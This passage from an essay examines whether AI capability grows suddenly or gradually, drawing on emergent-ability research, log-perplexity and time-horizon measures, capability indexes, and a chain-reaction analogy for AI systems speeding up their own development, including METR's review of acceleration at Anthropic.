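This contrast applies to healthspan more than to lifespan. Apart from Calment's record, lifespan has no reference point, and neither does AI capability. AI is therefore more like strong life extension than like the modest goal of extending healthspan, which people readily welcome.

Years also form a scale with equal intervals. The year from 80 to 81 is as long as the year from 120 to 121, whereas ten points on an AI benchmark may be a small improvement in one part of the range and a large one in another. This difference matters less than it might seem. Equal years are not equally good, which is why the body that decides what Britain's National Health Service should pay for counts quality-adjusted life years. García-Barranquero notes that there is no species-wide measure of healthspan. Moody also disagreed with Lucke and Hall about strong life extension, even though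 they were all counting years. In the same way, people with a perfect measure of AI capability would still argue about which point on it mattered.

A more serious difference is that a life-extending drug mostly benefits and endangers the person who takes it, and she can stop taking it. The contrast is only partial, since longer lives would also affect other people if they led to crowding or entrenched rulers. But an AI model affects others from the day of its release, and most of them have no say in it.

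Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same difficulty. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that if superintelligence went well, it would hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old now. People could then expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone at once would therefore raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

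The general formula is 1 − 40/*L*, where *L* is the number of years people could expect to live after a success. Its value rises smoothly as *L* grows, so on this calculation a gain of 1,360 years differs from a gain of 20 only in degree.

The surgery analogy fails in that everyone would have to undergo the same operation, whatever risk each person would accept. If success added 20 years, the same formula would let someone with 10 years left accept a risk of up to 67%, but someone with 60 years left a risk of only 25%. A reader commenting on the LessWrong page for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also objected that the analogy leaves out the patient's wishes, such as wanting one's children to have happy lives or the world not to end, and hands the decision to a social planner. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and his arithmetic is sound on those terms, but the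 result can't be treated as their consent.

Lifespans would also increase slowly. Even if a perfect treatment for ageing appeared tomorrow, nobody would turn 500 for more than 370 years. People could see how the first 130-year-olds were doing before deciding about 150. Han and de Magalhães also expect the treatments to come gradually, because human trials take so long, and they count on societies having time to adapt. Nothing similar limits how quickly developers can move from one level of AI capability to the next.

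Life extension also has a feedback effect. Someone who gains ten years may live to receive the next treatment, and if treatments ever added more than a year of life expectancy per year, she might keep living for a very long time. But her survival does little to bring the next treatment forward unless she is a capable biologist who can help develop it. An AI system that can write software and run experiments can work directly on its successor. Anthropic and OpenAI already define thresholds by this effect. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's corresponds to a doubling of the rate of AI progress and OpenAI's to a fivefold increase that lasts for several months. Medicine has not needed such a threshold because drugs don't help design new drugs.

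## Have AI abilities appeared suddenly, or does the suddenness come from the measure?

If gradual gains in AI capability become a change in kind, a break should appear between two neighbouring models. Researchers began looking for such breaks in earnest in 2022, and soon disagreed about whether abilities were appearing suddenly or scoring rules were making steady progress look sudden.

### Emergent abilities

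*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The idea comes from Anderson's essay "More Is Different."

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) gives arithmetic as one example. The models had to solve problems such as adding two three-digit numbers, and only exactly right answers counted. Scores for versions of GPT-3 stayed near zero over a very wide range of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, but their scores rose at about 10²³ operations.

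If abilities really appear this suddenly, careful tests of one model reveal little about what the next larger one can do. There would also be a break between systems that cannot add and systems that can, which a difference in kind requires. But LaMDA needed about five times as much computing power to train as GPT-3 did to gain the same skill, so even on this evidence the break does not occur at a fixed amount of computing power.

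Wei and colleagues themselves raised the further doubt that a score counting only exactly right answers could make steady improvement look abrupt. On several tasks, they found that the models' underlying error fell smoothly while their scores stayed near the level of guessing.

### Ten tokens that must all be right

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo turned that doubt into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word or number. Suppose an answer takes ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

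| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Right answers expected on a 200-question test | Average number of tries until one answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 1,024 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 1.2 | 165 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 5.6 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 21 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 70 | 3 |

The first column rises in equal steps, while the second stays close to zero and then rises sharply. The size of the test increases the contrast, because a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would get every answer wrong on about four out of five such tests, and a graph of those results would show no ability. Real mistakes are not independent, since a model that forgets to carry a digit may get several other digits wrong, but the curve still has this shape.

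Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. When they regraded GPT-3's arithmetic by how many changes would turn its answer into the right one, the jumps became steady improvement. They also surveyed the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% occurred under two scoring rules. One was the exact match. The other gave a point only if the model put the highest probability on the right option, so a model could improve for a long time but score only once the right option overtook the wrong ones. Finally, they produced apparently emergent abilities in image-recognition systems, where nobody had reported any, by choosing harsh scoring rules.

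This argument is convincing about predictability, since someone who had followed per-token accuracy could have forecast that whole answers would soon start to come out right. It is less convincing as a reason to call the jump unreal, because some answers, such as the code to a safe, are useful only when they are completely correct.

How much the jump matters also depends on whether someone can easily check the answers. A thief who can try as many codes as he likes will get in after an average of about 1,000 tries with the model at 0.5, 35 with the one at 0.7 and 3 with the one at 0.9, so for him the models differ only in how many tries they take. If the safe locks after five wrong codes, the same three models give him chances of 0.5%, 13% and 88%. The first is then almost useless to him, while the last will probably get him in.

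### What later studies added

Some jumps seem to remain when the score changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on certain tasks models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a particular value, even when the researchers used smooth scores.

In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues offered a different account, in which a jump can be real for each model while the underlying trend is smooth. They trained small models many times, changing only the random starting point. Some runs learned the task and others never did, and larger models succeeded more often. With only one run per size, there might appear to be a leap even though the chance of success rose gradually. Companies usually train a very large model only once, so they have to guess the chance of success from a single outcome.

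Also in 2025, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell objected to the use of the word "emergence". In physics, they argued, it means that a system can now be described in a new and simpler way at a higher level, as when a fluid's pressure and flow can be calculated without tracking each molecule. A sudden rise in a score does not show that this has happened. Their standard is close to the one for a difference in kind, and to meet it, researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings as well as its scores.

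Although a harsh score can create a jump that the underlying ability lacks, an average can hide many small jumps. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) tracked the error of five English language models on a million unseen tokens during training. The error on an individual token often rose or fell suddenly, and in much the same way across training runs. Averaging over the million tokens smooths out most of these changes.

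### Log-perplexity and the abilities that came with it

The largest claim about sudden abilities since Wei's paper concerns an average of exactly this sort. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models going back to GPT-3.5, in an article by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text that developers kept out of its training. If the text has *n* tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

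log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

where ln is the natural logarithm, the usual choice in machine learning. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, which add up to −2.30, so the log-perplexity is 0.77. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to that power, here about 2.15, which means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

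OpenAI measures its models on code from its own codebase. Pachocki described abilities that had appeared by the time a model reached each of three levels on this measure, and he expects more at a fourth.

| Log-perplexity | What appeared | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
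| About 0.76 | New results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown | About 50% |

The last column gives the same information in another form (*e* raised to minus the log-perplexity), and it makes the progress look slight. But the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so the same improvement looks much larger over a long text. Compared with GPT-3.5, a model at 0.76 typically gives a correct run of ten tokens about ten times the probability, and a correct run of a hundred tokens about ten billion times.

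Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model at about 0.76, the model began solving, one after another, questions that he and his colleagues had long thought about. If he is right, an ability can appear that nobody predicted from a number that kept falling, which meets both halves of the definition of an emergent ability.

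The evidence linking particular levels to particular abilities is weaker. Pachocki chose the levels with hindsight, and there are only three of them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in the newsletter thezvi, notes that lower perplexity and better mathematics go together, but that much else about the models was improving at the same time. Schaeffer's argument also applies to proofs. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each right with probability 0.95, it completes the proof 0.6% of the time. At 0.99, it does so 37% of the time. A model may therefore have come close on many open problems for months before it began to solve them, which would explain why the solutions, though real, arrived together.

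It is also unclear when step-by-step reasoning arrived. Pachocki dates it to GPT-4, released in 2023, and says that GPT-4's skill at reasoning in steps led developers to train for it deliberately. The first models trained this way were released in the autumn of 2024. The ability may have been latent in GPT-4, but people using GPT-4 did not have access to it.

### A steeper curve since February 2026

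OpenAI's figures show a second kind of suddenness, in the rate of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, which cover 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about a year at the later rate, but would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier one.

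The earlier line does not describe what happened very well, though. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then hardly moved. According to thezvi, GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. So OpenAI's models improved quickly, stalled for a long time, then improved quickly again, and the stall accounts for much of the difference between the two slopes.

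Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the number of tokens. If a model's errors on a passage add up to 900 and the tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If another tokenizer uses longer pieces and produces 950 tokens, the same total gives 0.95, although the model predicts the text no worse. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024. If its figures do not correct for this, they hide some progress between 2023 and 2024 and make the early line too flat, but a change in 2024 cannot have produced a bend in 2026.

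OpenAI also acknowledges that it used a small amount of text. Since the text is OpenAI's own code, a model trained on more code of the same sort could score better without being more capable in general. However, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819, about the level of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably did not train on OpenAI's codebase, so a low figure does not seem to require such training. Thezvi doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and that view seems more likely.

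If the bend is real, there is an ordinary explanation for it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company applied a backlog of ideas and a stock of unused computing power within a few months. Pachocki likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only in smaller part to AI systems helping to design their successors.

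Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that large discontinuities are rare, and part of its safety plan assumes that AI progress will be approximately continuous. If so, developers could test their safeguards on each generation of models and improve them before the next. But the paper means that progress is continuous relative to computing power and research effort, and it leaves open how fast those inputs might grow. Capability could therefore rise steeply from one month to the next without counting as discontinuous. OpenAI's curve is plotted against calendar time. If gw is right, plotting the same models against the work that went into them would probably produce a much straighter line.

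The DeepMind assumption may well be true, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because safety researchers, legislatures and schools need calendar time to adjust. If a company makes two years' worth of progress in six months, these groups have only six months to adjust, even if progress is smooth when measured in other units.

Competition between companies also affects how sudden progress looks to the public. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports that GPT-4 held first place on one index of AI capability for about a year, and that since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The jumps between leaders are also smaller now. If only one company had released models, and only once a year, the public would have seen a few large leaps and perhaps drawn different conclusions about the technology.

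### Does "a big jump" have a fixed size?

Calling a gain in capability a "jump" assumes that some gains are larger than others, and whether that makes sense depends on the scale. An **ordinal** scale gives only an order, like the places in a race, where the runner-up may have finished a hundredth of a second or a minute behind the winner. On an **interval** scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C, although 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A **ratio** scale also has a true zero, as length does, so we can say that one thing is twice as long as another. To call one step in a series bigger than the rest, we need at least an interval scale.

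People often assume that AI intelligence can be measured on a scale with equal units. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from the newsletter Notes from the Circus, quotes Sam Altman's remark that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and his claims about the value of increasing intelligence linearly. It objects that "linearly" means something here only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence. It makes the same objection to ranking models by school year, from preschooler to clever teenager, because the years of school may be a series of different developments rather than distances along a line.

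Gregory Lewis made the most thorough version of this argument in August 2026. He argued that nobody has an interval scale of AI capability. Every available measure records something related to capability, and that relation could stretch or squeeze the scale at any point. Such distortion mostly preserves the order of the models, so a better score is usually evidence of a better model, but it does not preserve the size of the gaps between them.

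Pachocki's measure, log-perplexity, has a definite unit, and "7.1 times as fast" is a meaningful statement about it but a doubtful one about capability. Pachocki notes that no model can reach a loss of 0, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, and that nobody knows where the floor is. If the floor were 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same reduction would have removed a quarter. He expects smaller and smaller reductions in loss to bring larger and larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so he doesn't regard equal steps in loss as equal steps in capability either.

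### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure runs into the same trouble. Its staff give people with the right skills a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each task takes them. They then let an AI model try the same tasks. The model's **time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is

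σ(α(ln *h* − ln *t*))

where α sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped curve, called the logistic function, that turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 2 into 88% and −1 into 27%.

Time horizon looks like a ratio scale, since a two-hour task is exactly twice as long as a one-hour task. Lewis asks what follows if we treat it as a measure of capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is more than the whole distance from zero to Opus 4.5, so one minor version would be a greater advance than the entire previous history of AI. If we count doublings instead, the jump is fairly modest, since Opus 4.6 gained 1.3 doublings and getting from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5 had taken 8.2. The data give no reason to prefer either way of counting.

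The figures are also very uncertain. Understanding AI gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. At the lower end, Opus 4.6 would have been barely ahead of its predecessor, which was estimated at just under 5 hours.

Lewis prefers to count doublings of the time horizon. He notes that each doubling goes with an increase of about six percentage points in the simple share of METR's tasks a model completes, so time horizons rise exponentially with that share. The time a person needs for a problem also grows very steeply as the problem gets harder for them, so a good mathematician might be hundreds of times faster than a student without being hundreds of times better at mathematics. On this reading, the exponential curve in time horizons partly describes how long people take over hard tasks.

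Someone could reasonably argue that because employers pay for time, a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth about twice as much. Lewis takes this argument seriously but thinks the link is loose, because finishing an eight-hour test task is not the same as doing a day's work. METR's researchers are aware of such limits. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

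### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to build a scale is to combine many tests, as IQ does for people. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale so that people can compare models over time. Epoch, a research group, uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as having a capability *C* and each benchmark as having a difficulty *D*, and it assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be

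σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where α now stands for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores. The unit and the zero are conventions (Epoch sets GPT-5 at 150), and that does no harm, since the same is true of degrees Celsius.

Lewis objects that σ is a chosen curve, and that the choice determines which gains count as equal. With the logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is worth one unit and going from 50% to 88% is worth two. Another S-shaped curve might fit the same scores about as well and give a different ratio. He concedes that this alone would make only a small difference. A greater problem is that people write new benchmarks to suit the models available at the time. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, steady progress could look like an acceleration.

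Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the break in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. But Lewis points out that both measures came to rely on harder tests of reasoning at about the time when companies began releasing reasoning models, and that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as discriminating as earlier ones. The two measures may therefore both show a speed-up because of a shared flaw in their tests.

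Epoch AI also looked for the acceleration in four different metrics and found it in three. The fourth, an index built from a benchmark called WeirdML, fitted a single straight line. Two explanations fit this result. Epoch suggests that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not concentrated on. Lewis suggests that WeirdML is one unchanging test, so the makers of new benchmarks could not affect its trend.

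The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noticed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break was in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. If new tests had raised everybody's scores, both companies should have sped up together. The gap makes it likelier that something changed in the models, once per company, when each adopted the new kind of training on a large scale. This is not decisive, because a defender of Lewis could say that the new tests favoured whichever company had reasoning models first.

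Lewis's argument has limits, which he partly acknowledges. People can often rank differences that they cannot measure. Nobody has a good unit of democracy, yet the gap between the United States and North Korea is obviously larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on any sensible scale. The answers to closer questions, such as whether progress sped up by 40%, by 90% or not at all, depend on the scale used.

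### When two measures disagree about the order

Stretching a scale can change the size of a step but never the order of the models. Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder, has found a disagreement between measures that stretching can't explain. His December 2026 reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), included Anthropic's own loss figures and compared loss with a version of the capability index that Anthropic uses internally. These are the figures for OpenAI's models, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article.

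| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's version of the index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the index, 12 points behind o3. Rescaling the measures cannot make their rankings agree, so they must be measuring different things. Loss depends only on pretraining, while the index also reflects what reinforcement learning adds afterwards, and o3 had far more of that than GPT-4.5. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

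Anthropic's index includes many private tests, and according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Epoch AI's public index gives o3 a score of 147.06, so the two versions' scores for that model are at least close. GPT-4.5's ranking below o3 is unlikely to be a quirk, since o1 and o3 made step-by-step reasoning famous.

From GPT-4o to o3, loss was practically flat while the index rose by 22 points. Someone who watched only the loss would have concluded that nothing was happening while models learned to reason through long problems. Kaplan takes this as a reason not to set a limit on AI by loss alone, though he calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

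Pachocki had already listed this weakness, noting that reasoning in steps greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The accounts differ in how they describe the second stage. Pachocki thinks of it mostly as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already put there. On that view, GPT-4o already had most of the abilities o1 displayed, and the real change had come earlier. The distinction between latent and displayed abilities matters most when a company publishes a model that others can download and train further, because anyone with the skill can then draw out its latent abilities. Users of a model that stays on the company's computers get only the abilities it displays.

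### Which measures bear on what people care about

The claim that systems on one side of a line can do something and systems on the other side cannot does not require an interval scale. Whether a model has proved a theorem that no person had proved, for example, is a yes-or-no question, and the answer does not depend on any index of capability. In this respect, a difference in kind is easier to establish than a large difference in degree. But the claim must specify the task, the success rate and the number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries can eventually open a safe whose lock allows unlimited attempts, but probably not one whose lock allows only three.

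Lewis similarly suggests replacing questions about AI in general with questions about things people already count. To find out whether AI is a serious threat to computer security, we can look at the number of attacks, the price of insurance against them and reported security holes. He thinks economic figures are the least bad summary of AI as a whole, because everyone understands what it would mean for unemployment to double, while an index reaching 300 has no clear meaning.

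Companies have begun to publish figures of this sort about their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. None of this looks sudden, but a manager who had stopped assigning people to monitor training runs would have seen a sudden change.

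In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such figures with forecasts that extend METR's time horizons. He finds that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. He blames benchmarks made of tidy tasks that a computer can mark. METR's *Notes* similarly report that about half of the recent AI agents' software fixes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests were not good enough for the software's maintainers, who decide what goes into the program, to accept. A score of 60% on that benchmark might then mean about 30% by the maintainers' standard.

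Real work is a better guide than benchmarks to what AI has already changed, but the evidence arrives late. Attacks, job losses and accepted software fixes come after a model's release, and an official deciding whether to permit that release needs evidence beforehand. She has to rely on loss, indexes and tests of particular abilities, all of which can miss a change or exaggerate it. The best of these is probably a test of the specific ability she is worried about. She should score it by whether the model completes the whole task, but also record the number of attempts and the smoother partial score, where a coming jump would show first.

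## Could a gradual gain cross a real boundary?

An official who chooses the right ability to test may still have to invent the score that counts as too high. Her task would be easier if there were a real boundary to find. Nature has some, such as the freezing point of water. A nuclear reactor is a better model for AI, because the products of its reaction cause more of the same reaction.

### Chain reactions

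When a neutron splits a uranium atom, two or three new neutrons usually fly out. Some of them escape or run into other materials, and the rest split more atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. One split leads to *k* more, those lead to *k* × *k*, and so on, so the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

The total is 2 splits if *k* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, there is no finite total, and the reaction continues until the fuel runs down or someone intervenes.

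In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, in Chicago, from layers of graphite and uranium. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so each layer raised *k* slightly. With one of these ordinary layers, the reaction went from dying out to sustaining itself. The tolerance premise, that one more layer never makes the difference, is false here, and physicists can say which layer made it. The change is a superficial difference in kind, in Adler's sense, but its cutoff is principled, because the reason for putting the boundary at *k* = 1 is not a reason for putting it at 0.97.

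Fermi's team also worked out in advance which layer would bring the pile to the critical point. If the total is 1/(1 − *k*), then one divided by the total is 1 − *k*, which shrinks towards zero as the pile grows. The team tracked this value by counting neutrons as they built.

The boundary is hard to notice over a short period, though. Over the first ten rounds, a reaction with *k* = 0.99 produces 9.6 splits per initial split, and a reaction with *k* = 1.01 produces 10.5. After 1,000 rounds, the totals are 100 and about 2.1 million. Growth just above the boundary can also be slow. When Fermi let *k* reach about 1.0006, the number of neutrons took roughly two minutes to double, because just under 1% of neutrons emerge seconds or minutes late. Without those late neutrons, the number would have doubled every second or two.

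### AI that helps to build AI

Researchers at AI companies now use the current model for much of the work of building the next one, so a better model may speed up the research that produces an even better one. People call this recursive self-improvement but disagree about what the phrase means. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that some writers use it for any feedback at all, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI that works without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase only for a system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself, and adds, "We are not there yet".

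If any feedback counts, computing crossed the boundary long ago, since better chips have always helped engineers design better chips. Full automation is a more interesting line, but crossing it does not settle whether progress will speed up. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explosion need not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and machines could end up doing more work for smaller gains.

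They ask instead whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding people and chips. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. By one measure, it rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. For progress to keep accelerating, 1% more efficiency must raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. The table shows what happens above and below that threshold for an imaginary company whose efficiency starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate that would multiply it by 2.7 in a year.

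| Rise in the rate of improvement for each 1% gain in efficiency | Efficiency after 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 2.6 | 58 | 613 |
| 1.0% | 2.7 | 148 | 8,103 |
| 1.1% | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

In the last row, the formula gives infinity after ten years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something must eventually bring the response back below 1%.

The comparison with uranium is imperfect because a chain reaction below the critical point stops, while the company in the first row still improves more than 600-fold in nine years, at a percentage rate that slowly falls. The boundary therefore separates falling rates of improvement from rising ones, and a society could still have plenty to worry about on the slower side. The three companies are also within about a tenth of each other after a year, when an official would most like to know which one she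 is dealing with.

### Current estimates

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) start with the case in which AI systems do all the research. Forecasters describe this case with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. If effort grows by 1%, software becomes *r*% more efficient. The same chips can then run *r*% more AI researchers, who improve the software by a further *r* × *r*%, and so on. Here *r* plays the same role as *k* did in the pile.

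Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. They describe this evidence as limited, and it is based on past work by human researchers, who may run into diminishing returns at a different rate from machines.

AI does not yet do all the research, so the condition is harder to meet today. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1. They put *r* at 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third quantity is how much one more point on the index increases research effort. It is almost unknown, but it would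 have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per index point. They base this on a report from Anthropic's engineers that AI made them about four times as productive, and on the index's 16-point rise since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had.

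The two papers are hard to combine. With *r* at 1.2, the required gain falls from 15% to 13%, and with *r* at 1.9 it falls to 8%, which is below the estimate of 9%. So someone who used the highest published *r* and believed the engineers could conclude that the threshold had already been crossed. Both steps are doubtful, and Chan and colleagues say that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. Still, even if a boundary is sharp in theory, our uncertainty about where we stand can be greater than our distance from it.

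### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. The company shared the scores of unreleased models and let METR interview about 15 of its staff. According to extracts in thezvi, METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

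Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of that acceleration. On those figures, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before.

This is strong evidence of feedback, but it does not show that the feedback has reached the critical point. A reaction with *k* = 0.5 doubles its initial input but still dies out. The theoretical condition also assumes that people and chips stay fixed, and no company has kept them fixed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic did anything similar, part of the speed-up came from buying more machine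 labour. The figure of 1.9 is also uncertain because equal steps on a capability index may not be equal gains. Acceleration can have other causes too, and Epoch AI attributed an earlier one to the arrival of reasoning models.

Thezvi draws a darker conclusion, saying that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would take effect within twelve months. But it added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's judgement that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model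 felt about 12 times as productive as without AI. If they were right, the company's progress had sped up far less than its staff had, as one would expect if something other than staff time, such as computing power for experiments, limits much of the work.

The episode bears on whether anyone would notice the boundary in time. Thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Sixteen weeks after 15 July, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of that date had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that five days after the review, Anthropic said it had met its threshold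 for research acceleration, based on the models it expected to build next.

Outsiders could not have done better by themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by arguing that the details would show rivals how to go faster. He may be right, but the public has to rely on METR's word. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Legislators therefore can't monitor progress as Fermi did, by counting neutrons after each layer, until a company decides to publish its data.

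### Why the boundary can move

The critical point is a feedback rate of 1, and reaching it depends on more than the model. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips might use a model to push its rate above 1, while a university laboratory with eight chips could download the same model and stay far below that. The rate can also fall again while models keep improving.

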